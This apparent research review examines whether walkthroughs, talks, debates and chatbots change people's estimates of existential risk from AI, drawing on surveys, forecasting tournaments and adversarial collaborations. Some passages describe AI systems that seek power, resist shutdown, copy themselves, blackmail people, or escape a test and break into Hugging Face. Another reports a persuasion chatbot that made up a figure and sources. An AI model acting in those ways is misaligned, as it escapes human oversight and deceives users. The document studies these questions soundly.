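| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 5.2% |
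| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.26% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 0.25% |

Carlsmith's result was about 5 per cent, and he would have added a point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. He didn't put much weight on the exact figure. His estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and optimistic or pessimistic values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for each premise. Changing one premise could account for a rise of that size. His result would have doubled if he had put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at 80 per cent instead of 40.

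The sceptic in the table changes only two of Carlsmith's premises and gets a twentieth of his risk estimate. The two new figures come from superforecasters who reviewed his report and gave their final forecasts in 2023. The sceptic keeps Carlsmith's estimate of how hard alignment is, but the superforecasters themselves thought it was even harder, giving that premise 58 per cent. They were also more confident than he was that companies would be able to build such systems and would want to. They disagreed with him about how much damage misaligned systems would do and whether people would stop them in time. A walkthrough that mostly explained why alignment is difficult would have told them little they didn't already accept.

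Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also mislead. The superforecasters' six figures, including only 40 per cent for the last premise, multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but they put the overall probability at 1 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' results. Carlsmith mentions two other possible causes. People may find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. Someone who gives every premise 90 per cent ends up with 73 per cent after three premises and 53 per cent after six, so splitting the same story into more premises can make it look less likely.

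Using fewer steps, however, can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to the longer version. The table is most useful for finding where two people disagree. If one says 5 per cent and the other says 0.25 per cent, they can compare the rows and discuss the two that differ.

### Does the case need a rogue AI?

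Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to centre the case for existential risk on AI that escapes human control. People are used to technology that someone ultimately controls, so many find a rogue AI implausible and may then dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. In Nielsen's view, the more basic danger is the power that very capable AI would provide, whether people or machines use it.

Science may contain what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Some scientists who had been working towards them stopped and published a warning. An AI that greatly sped up research might find such a recipe centuries early, and help people use it who could never have done so alone. In the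 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 people and made sarin, a nerve gas. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. Their attacks had limited success, but with expert help they might have killed far more people.

An AI that did exactly what its user wanted could still cause this kind of catastrophe, so alignment in that sense would not prevent it. A company could train its own models to refuse, but others could build or modify models that didn't. Nielsen thinks some alignment work has made things worse. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success intensified the race to build more powerful AI.

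The 2022 interviews give some support to the claim that the usual argument doesn't address the concerns of people who are worried about AI for other reasons. Seventeen of the researchers said they were more concerned about misuse of AI than about misaligned AGI. Carlsmith's calculation leaves out misuse, so someone who gets 0.25 per cent from his premises could consistently think that AI poses a much larger risk overall.

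A walkthrough based on misuse would also have disputed steps, because a doubter would have to accept that a recipe for ruin exists, that AI would make it available, and that other safeguards would fail. Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material, and use the police and intelligence services, with AI to help. But he expects this to work for a while and then fail as AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to slow AI's effects, could agree about the danger and still expect the safeguards to hold.

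## Does a short conversation, talk or text change minds?

Short presentations of the case for AI risk make some people more concerned, usually by a few percentage points, and seem to affect newcomers most. Nobody has yet shown that they lastingly change the minds of experts who started out sceptical. The largest reported effects come from studies without a comparison group. The one experiment that randomly assigned texts to AI experts was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

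### Gates's follow-up with AI researchers

Five to six months after the 2022 interviews, Gates wrote again to 86 of the 97 AI researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who answered, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for one conversation of an hour or less with a stranger.

These results are hard to interpret, because the question about beliefs allowed only yes or no. It didn't ask which belief had changed or in which direction. Someone who now expected AGI sooner could answer yes, and so could someone who had found the arguments weaker than expected. Gates had also made the case in person before asking whether it had worked, so some may have said yes to be polite. The study also had no control group. Between the interviews and the follow-up, Google announced a language model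 three times the size of GPT-3, so some researchers might have changed their views even if they had never talked to Gates.

Gates also asked 58 of the 97 researchers during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything. 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. Those who said yes were 41 per cent of the people asked and 25 per cent of all 97. The true share was probably between these two figures, because Gates made this a regular question only in later interviews and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unmoved.

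People who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (the correlation was 0.49). That suggests their first answer reflected more than a passing mood, although some people may have said yes both times out of politeness. But saying yes was barely correlated with calling the alignment argument valid (0.01) or the shutdown argument valid (0.10). It was also practically unrelated to whether the person had already heard of AI alignment. This is some evidence against the deficit explanation, because people new to the subject had the most to learn. With 58 people, though, Gates could easily have missed a modest relationship, and there were faint signs that newcomers reported more lasting effects.

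Some of the changes of mind were probably about when AGI would arrive. Thirty researchers said at some point that it never would, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates's team checked four of those nine conversations, and in each the estimate came after the denial.

Gates then looked at which researchers were more receptive. Researchers were rarely concerned unless they believed AGI would eventually arrive. Those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, and those who accepted them had published more highly cited work on average, so the doubters weren't simply the most eminent researchers. Receptiveness varied little with age or between industry and academia. Reinforcement learning researchers seemed more sympathetic than computer vision researchers, but Gates warned against trusting the comparison between subfields. Gates examined dozens of relationships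 without adjusting for their number, so some of them are probably flukes. Neither a researcher's timelines nor their sympathy with the arguments predicted whether the interview would still matter to them months later.

### Giving experts something to read

Field tested the effect of reading by randomly assigning AI experts one of four short texts. Participants rated the survey's statements about AI risk from 1 to 5, read their text for under five minutes, and then rated the statements again. One text was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. Another came from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is mostly about dangerous technologies other than AI. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AGI arriving soon. The control group read a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential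 risk.

Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the differences were too small to tell apart from chance. Field suggests that the experts held coherent worldviews that a short text couldn't shift, but the experiment was too small to show this. If the 87 were spread evenly, about 22 people read each text, and comparing two groups that size could well miss an effect of half a point on the five-point scale.

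Larger experiments on the public suggest that a short text has a smaller effect than that. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI and showed a control group none. In two of their three experiments, each with thousands of people, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. Field could not have detected a change that small. Also, only Russell's text explained the alignment problem, so Field tested something like a walkthrough on only about 22 people, who had no chance to raise objections.

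The choice of text may matter, but the evidence shows which texts researchers like, not whether they change researchers' minds. In a pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate a set of introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers and rated a talk by Carlsmith lowest. Several wanted evidence instead of philosophy and disliked the emphasis on fear. This fits Hobbhahn's impression that technical problems were a better opening than extinction. But a reader of the study pointed out that the favourite, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, spends little time explaining AI risk. Sceptics may like such a text because it contains fewer claims they would have to accept.

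### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised its argument in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

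In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after an event that was close to a walkthrough with room for objections. On average, attendees put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, at about 51 per cent before the event and 57 per cent after it. Their table leaves out one person who had previously heard nothing about the subject.

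| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their estimates most, as the deficit explanation predicts. The groups started with similar estimates, so a ceiling on the scale doesn't explain why the well-informed moved less. But the similar starting estimates also count against the deficit explanation, because if lack of information kept people calm, those who knew little should have arrived less worried. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, though, so those who knew little were probably more worried than equally uninformed people elsewhere.

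The fall among experts means little, since it came from two people who lowered their estimates by about 20 points each. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, which is a bigger limitation for the present question. The answer categories were also too coarse to detect some changes among sceptics. The lowest was "under 5 per cent", so a person who went from 0.1 to 4 per cent would have counted as unmoved.

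There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. Attendees answered the same questions again right after the talk, and although the poll was anonymous, they knew which view the speaker had argued for. Soares was also one of the two people who analysed the results. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the talk left some of them unconvinced, the reported average rise is too high.

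Average confidence also rose, most among people who had known only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. It could also reflect the speaker's skill, since an hour is a short time in which to become surer about a question on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Experiments on the public

Before-and-after studies of the general public give similar figures. According to Barten's *Paper summary*, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch adults news articles or videos about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Again, the study had no control group, and participants gave both answers in the same sitting.

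Part of such a rise may have little to do with the argument. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the risk, read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. The average rose by only about 1.3 points. A fifth of participants raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. One of the eleven arguments was a sham, introduced as a reason why AI might threaten humanity but claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but only two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates.

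AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and the poll's figures varied with details such as whether people typed a number or moved a slider. Still, anyone who measures a rise after a real argument should check what effect a sham argument would have had.

How researchers ask about change matters even more. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, and 79 per cent then said they had become more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, people had to give a number before and after, and only 20 per cent raised theirs. The materials and participants were different, but "are you more concerned now?" is close to a leading question. The 51 per cent in Gates's follow-up came from a question of this type.

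Controlled experiments do find real effects, but these aren't always due to good reasoning. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans were assigned to read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI risk, or to a control group. The fearful article raised perceptions of the risk most. Nine per cent of its readers called existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers found that article less credible, which weakened its effect, but the fear it caused more than made up for this.

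Alarm doesn't always lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out what might mobilise the public. Existential risk was the least effective theme, and messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, worked better. A campaigner could reasonably switch to those themes, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whether the argument about misalignment is sound.

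### When the other side gets to answer

The direction in which people change their minds can depend on whether they also see counterarguments. In the first round of its poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, but wondered whether that would reverse the result again.

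At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92 per cent said they were prepared to change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell.

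The vote is weak evidence. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it isn't clear how many people replied. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, which doesn't follow from a swing of 3 points. If 10 per cent had moved towards concern and 13 per cent away from it, the swing would have been the same.

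Even so, the debate and the poll give some reason to doubt that a presentation by one side would change the minds of informed sceptics. They already know the counterarguments, so they are more like the Toronto audience than like someone who reads a single article. There were counterarguments at Harvard too, but Soares was there to answer them and no committed opponent was present.

### One researcher who stayed sceptical

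In the blog post *AI Safety*, a researcher who had encountered few arguments about existential risk describes a conversation about it. Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, who work on AI safety, had invited people to talk for 30 to 60 minutes. They planned to explain briefly why they were worried and leave time for questions and objections. The researcher thought the format was great and generally agreed with their description of the current world, but remained sceptical.

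Several of the researcher's reasons would remain even with more facts. The researcher thought that the case rested on logical and philosophical arguments, that evidence could settle few of the questions in advance, and that people are very bad at forecasting. The researcher also thought that AI systems trying to improve themselves might run into the coordination problems that slow down human teams, and that they would need feedback from the real world, which comes slowly. The researcher knew little of the philosophy and so gave a lot of weight to what experts seemed to agree on.

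At least one of the researcher's reasons looks like a misunderstanding. The researcher thought that arguments for existential risk relied on a kind of consciousness unlike ours, and could not imagine such a thing. But the argument about shutdown applies to any system that plans well enough, whether or not it is conscious. So a person can have a friendly conversation of this kind, still misunderstand the argument afterwards, and reject it partly for that reason.

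The conversation did help the researcher identify specific claims they doubted, an effect that comparing their estimates of the risk before and after would have missed. They asked for things to read, later found an introduction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo "useful and even-handed", and disputed two of its claims. One was that machines could easily escape the limits on human brains. The researcher replied that thinking a hundred times faster might not make a person much more capable.

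### Persuasion or better judgement?

The best evidence that one conversation can change a firmly held belief comes from research on conspiracy theories. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot instructed to talk them out of it. According to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found that 99 per cent of a sample of the chatbot's claims were true.

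This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain the alignment problem in an hour. The chatbot replied to each person's own reasons, as a good presenter would. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites later work in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence. The counterevidence therefore seems to have changed people's minds, at least for this kind of belief.

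The same method can also spread falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots told to promote a conspiracy theory succeeded, and that people rated them more highly than chatbots that argued against it. A shift in belief after a conversation is therefore poor evidence that people moved towards the truth. Requiring accuracy does give the truth an advantage, since chatbots limited to accurate information were far less able to promote conspiracies.

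That advantage is probably smaller for AI risk. Nobody can look up whether a future system would resist shutdown the way a fact-checker can look up whether jet fuel burns hot enough to weaken steel. A presenter, whether sceptical or alarmed, could state every fact correctly and still mislead people about how much follows from those facts.

Changing one belief also doesn't make people better at judging the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones on their own. A scholar who accepted the alignment argument after a walkthrough might be no better at judging the next argument for or against AI risk.

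*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) describes a chatbot that argues that AI is likely to kill everyone and tailors its replies to the user's doubts. Users can rate how helpful an answer was, from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46 on what appears to be a ten-point scale. But these came only from users who chose to leave a rating, and at least one zero came from someone who already agreed.

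In the discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, one user complained that the chatbot had made up a figure, a quotation and links to sources. Another asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the chatbot worked because its arguments were valid. But Samin also keeps its instructions private in case someone adapts them to argue for something false, which makes sense only if people can't reliably tell valid arguments from merely persuasive ones.

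Effects may also be smaller outside experiments. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had made little difference to their views. Velez concludes that survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are, because people in daily life can leave a persuasive conversation. Sceptical professors can also decline an invitation to discuss AI risk, and those who accept are probably more open to the idea than those who decline.

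### A trial for scholars outside machine learning

None of these studies tested sceptical economists, biologists or philosophers, but a trial could. Its organisers would pick people at random from university staff lists and offer to pay for their opinions on new technologies, without mentioning AI risk in the invitation. Participants would first type in their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as an exact number, so that small probabilities are recorded. They would also estimate how likely each step of the argument is, and answer factual questions, for example about how well engineers can explain what a language model does.

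The organisers would then assign each person at random to one of four conversations of 45 minutes:

- a walkthrough with someone who is worried about AI risk
- a shorter walkthrough followed by a reply from an informed sceptic
- the sceptic's case alone
- a conversation about something unrelated

The unrelated conversation has a precedent in *Just the Facts* (2026), a replication of the conspiracy experiment, where some participants discussed a topic such as cats versus dogs with the chatbot. This let the researchers measure how much beliefs would change without any attempt at persuasion. Beliefs about AI may change a lot on their own. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share of people who mention AI when asked for three likely causes of human extinction, which rose to 24 per cent from about 7 per cent in early 2023.

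People not involved in the conversations would ask participants for new estimates a week and six months later. Gates got replies from 95 per cent of the researchers contacted after a similar gap, so dropout need not be a serious problem.

The size of the trial would depend on how big an effect it had to detect. Suppose that 10 per cent of the people who begin below 1 per cent would be at 5 per cent or above six months after the unrelated conversation. If the walkthrough raised that share to 25 per cent, about 100 such sceptics in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If it raised the share only to 15 per cent, each group would need about 700. At 45 minutes each, 700 walkthroughs would take 525 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. A chatbot could give the walkthroughs at a much lower cost, but the result might not hold for a conversation with a person.

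To test whether people were judging the argument or merely being persuaded, the organisers could give a fifth group a walkthrough with a deliberate flaw in its reasoning, and explain the flaw after the trial. If the flawed version shifted people's views as much as the sound one, the shift would be weak evidence about the argument itself. The organisers could also ask everyone to state the best objection to each step, since people who understood the argument better should give stronger objections, even if they still rejected it.

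The factual questions would test the deficit explanation most directly. The organisers could check whether sceptics who got them wrong at the start became more worried as they learned the right answers, and whether they stayed more worried after hearing the sceptic's reply.

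## Does long debate between informed opponents bring agreement?

In two studies, informed people who disagreed about AI risk debated it for weeks or months and finished almost as far apart as they began. The second study is especially hard to reconcile with the deficit explanation, because its sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the subject and could explain the case for worrying about AI, but still thought a catastrophe this century very unlikely.

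### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. About half were superforecasters and half were experts (the institute's pages give the group sizes as 89 and 80, but are inconsistent about which is which). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had four stages of discussion, with incentives to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

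Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

| Median forecast, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

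The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on short-term questions, which gives little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk.

The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread. A reader noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

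People who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters differed most on AI, but the ratios between their estimates were similar for AI and nuclear war. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and, by another reader's calculation, about seven times for nuclear war (0.55 against 0.074 per cent). Not knowing about the alignment problem wouldn't make anyone less worried about nuclear war, so part of the gap on AI probably reflects a more general difference in outlook.

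Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that it would be puzzling for participants to change their forecasts so little if they had weighed the evidence methodically. They think people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence is only about the believers, though the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either.

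### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough to absorb them. This is the deficit explanation again, and the institute designed a second study partly to test it.

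*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in December 2025. In the tournament, the eleven sceptics had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1 per cent and had given good reasons. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent.

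The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and other material that the funder's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, more than a hundred times the length of a 45-minute walkthrough, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

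| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic's final estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth rise only corrected a typing error), and the sceptics' average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent.

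Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't explain much of the change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they hadn't expected governments and the public to take AI risk so seriously. One of the other three said they now better understood how often other species died out after humans arrived, which they could have learned from the debate.

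The strict definition of existential catastrophe doesn't explain the gap. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32 per cent and the median sceptic said 1 per cent.

### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. When giving the other side's arguments, the sceptics wrote that alignment is technically difficult, that instrumental convergence may be likely and that competition could make developers careless. The concerned participants wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both groups' lists closely matched the arguments the other side gave for itself. One sceptic also adopted the other side's tone, complaining of the sceptics' "smug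 dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

This comes close to a test in which sceptics state the case for AI risk and its defenders mark the answers, except that Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists themselves. Some participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the results "moderate evidence" against a failure to understand in the report's summary, but "strong evidence" in its conclusion. I think "moderate" is right, since a person can list an argument accurately without having thought it through.

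### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. They came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 37 questions, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. Each question asked about a possible event, and participants estimated how likely it was and what they would think of AI risk if it happened.

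Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the original estimate:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone's current estimate of the risk must equal the average of their possible later estimates, because anyone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried already. A crux is therefore useful only if its possible answers would lead them to different estimates.

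To measure the separation, Rosenberg and colleagues used a standard formula for how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Moving from 25 to 6.2 per cent gives a *D* of about 0.123, and moving from 25 to 29.7 per cent gives about 0.006. Weighted by the probability of each move, these average about 0.029. An infallible oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.562 by the same method, so the question is worth about 5 per cent as much. For at least half of the concerned participants, the best question on the list was worth at least this much. The corresponding figure for the sceptics was nearly 10 per cent.

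The same arithmetic limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will later raise their estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent.

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction by AI at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic considered the question about the researchers worthless. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and so might have no reason to follow them if they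 changed their minds.

### The best shared crux

The question most likely to reduce the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent.

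Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with one pair of participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

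Averaging the odds that Blake and Yael gave produces a combined 22 per cent chance of a yes. On that basis, the report gives an expected gap of 21.48 points, down about 5 per cent from 22.7. But the figures in the table average to about 21.7 points, a slightly smaller reduction. The 21.48 seems to come from applying a percentage from the report's logarithmic measure to a gap in ordinary points.

If the finding were made, Yael and Blake would end up further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer only if years passed without it and Yael became less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake to the finding, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

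Events in 2026 bear on the question but haven't settled it. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but this didn't show that they could also copy themselves, support themselves and survive attempts to shut them down. In October, METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which suggests that the models didn't have all three abilities.

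Participants also forecast whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20 against 10 per cent). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to which Claude contributed a crucial suggestion, probably qualifies. But both groups had said in advance that such a result would barely change their estimates of the risk, so there is little reason to expect it to bring their views closer.

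### What divided them

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent, but they disagreed about what would follow.

The sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that could overpower humanity. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, because of its cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this a 4 per cent chance. The concerned group replied that AI would speed up its own development, and that it could act through computers or through people it had paid or blackmailed.

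The two groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. The median concerned participant gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02 per cent. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to hunt them all down. Concerned participants answered that an AI might seek the resources people need to live, and people could die as a side effect. The sceptics trusted society to respond to early signs of danger, while concerned participants worried that competition would make AI companies reckless.

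These disputes stemmed from a difference in what each side thought needed explaining. The sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied the probabilities and got a small number, an approach one concerned participant called "default-success". The concerned group listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and also got a small number. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new. The analysis of podcast guests likewise found that most root disagreements were about causes and forecasts.

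People could agree on a fact and still disagree about what it implied for AI risk. Participants considered a future in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070. Ten thought this would suggest greater danger, eight thought it would suggest less, and four thought it would suggest neither. Each of the first two views had supporters in both groups. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

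### The next thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms, which included AI causing extinction, halving the human population or reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes such harm | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
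| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100. The last row implies that the concerned group puts the chance of severe harm at 40 per cent and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. So most of these sceptics don't think AI is safe, but they expect any disaster to come later and probably to leave survivors.

I wouldn't make too much of the agreement, since it depends on combining extinction with much milder outcomes, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000. Timing also matters a lot, because if the danger is centuries away, people may have time to learn how to control AI first.

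### Why so little movement?

Participants gave their opponents' judgement very little weight. The sceptics' median forecast moved by only 0.02 percentage points. If each side had given the other's forecast as much weight as its own, the two medians would have met at about 12.5 per cent by simple averaging, or about 1.8 per cent by averaging the odds.

That isn't necessarily stubbornness, because the participants mostly exchanged arguments, which are weak evidence to someone who distrusts that kind of argument. In other fields, opponents in adversarial collaborations often run new studies together, but even then many don't clearly change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of participating scholars described some change of belief, 24 per cent described none and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

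The forecasts about cruxes are also shaky. Participants estimated how high they would put the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median was 37 per cent. After about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17 per cent. People may be poor at predicting what would change their minds, so real events could bring the groups together more, or less, than the measurements suggest.

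With only 22 participants, one or two different recruits could have noticeably changed the medians. The concerned participants came through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, so they may have shared assumptions that worried researchers elsewhere don't hold. The project also had no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed during those two months without the debate.

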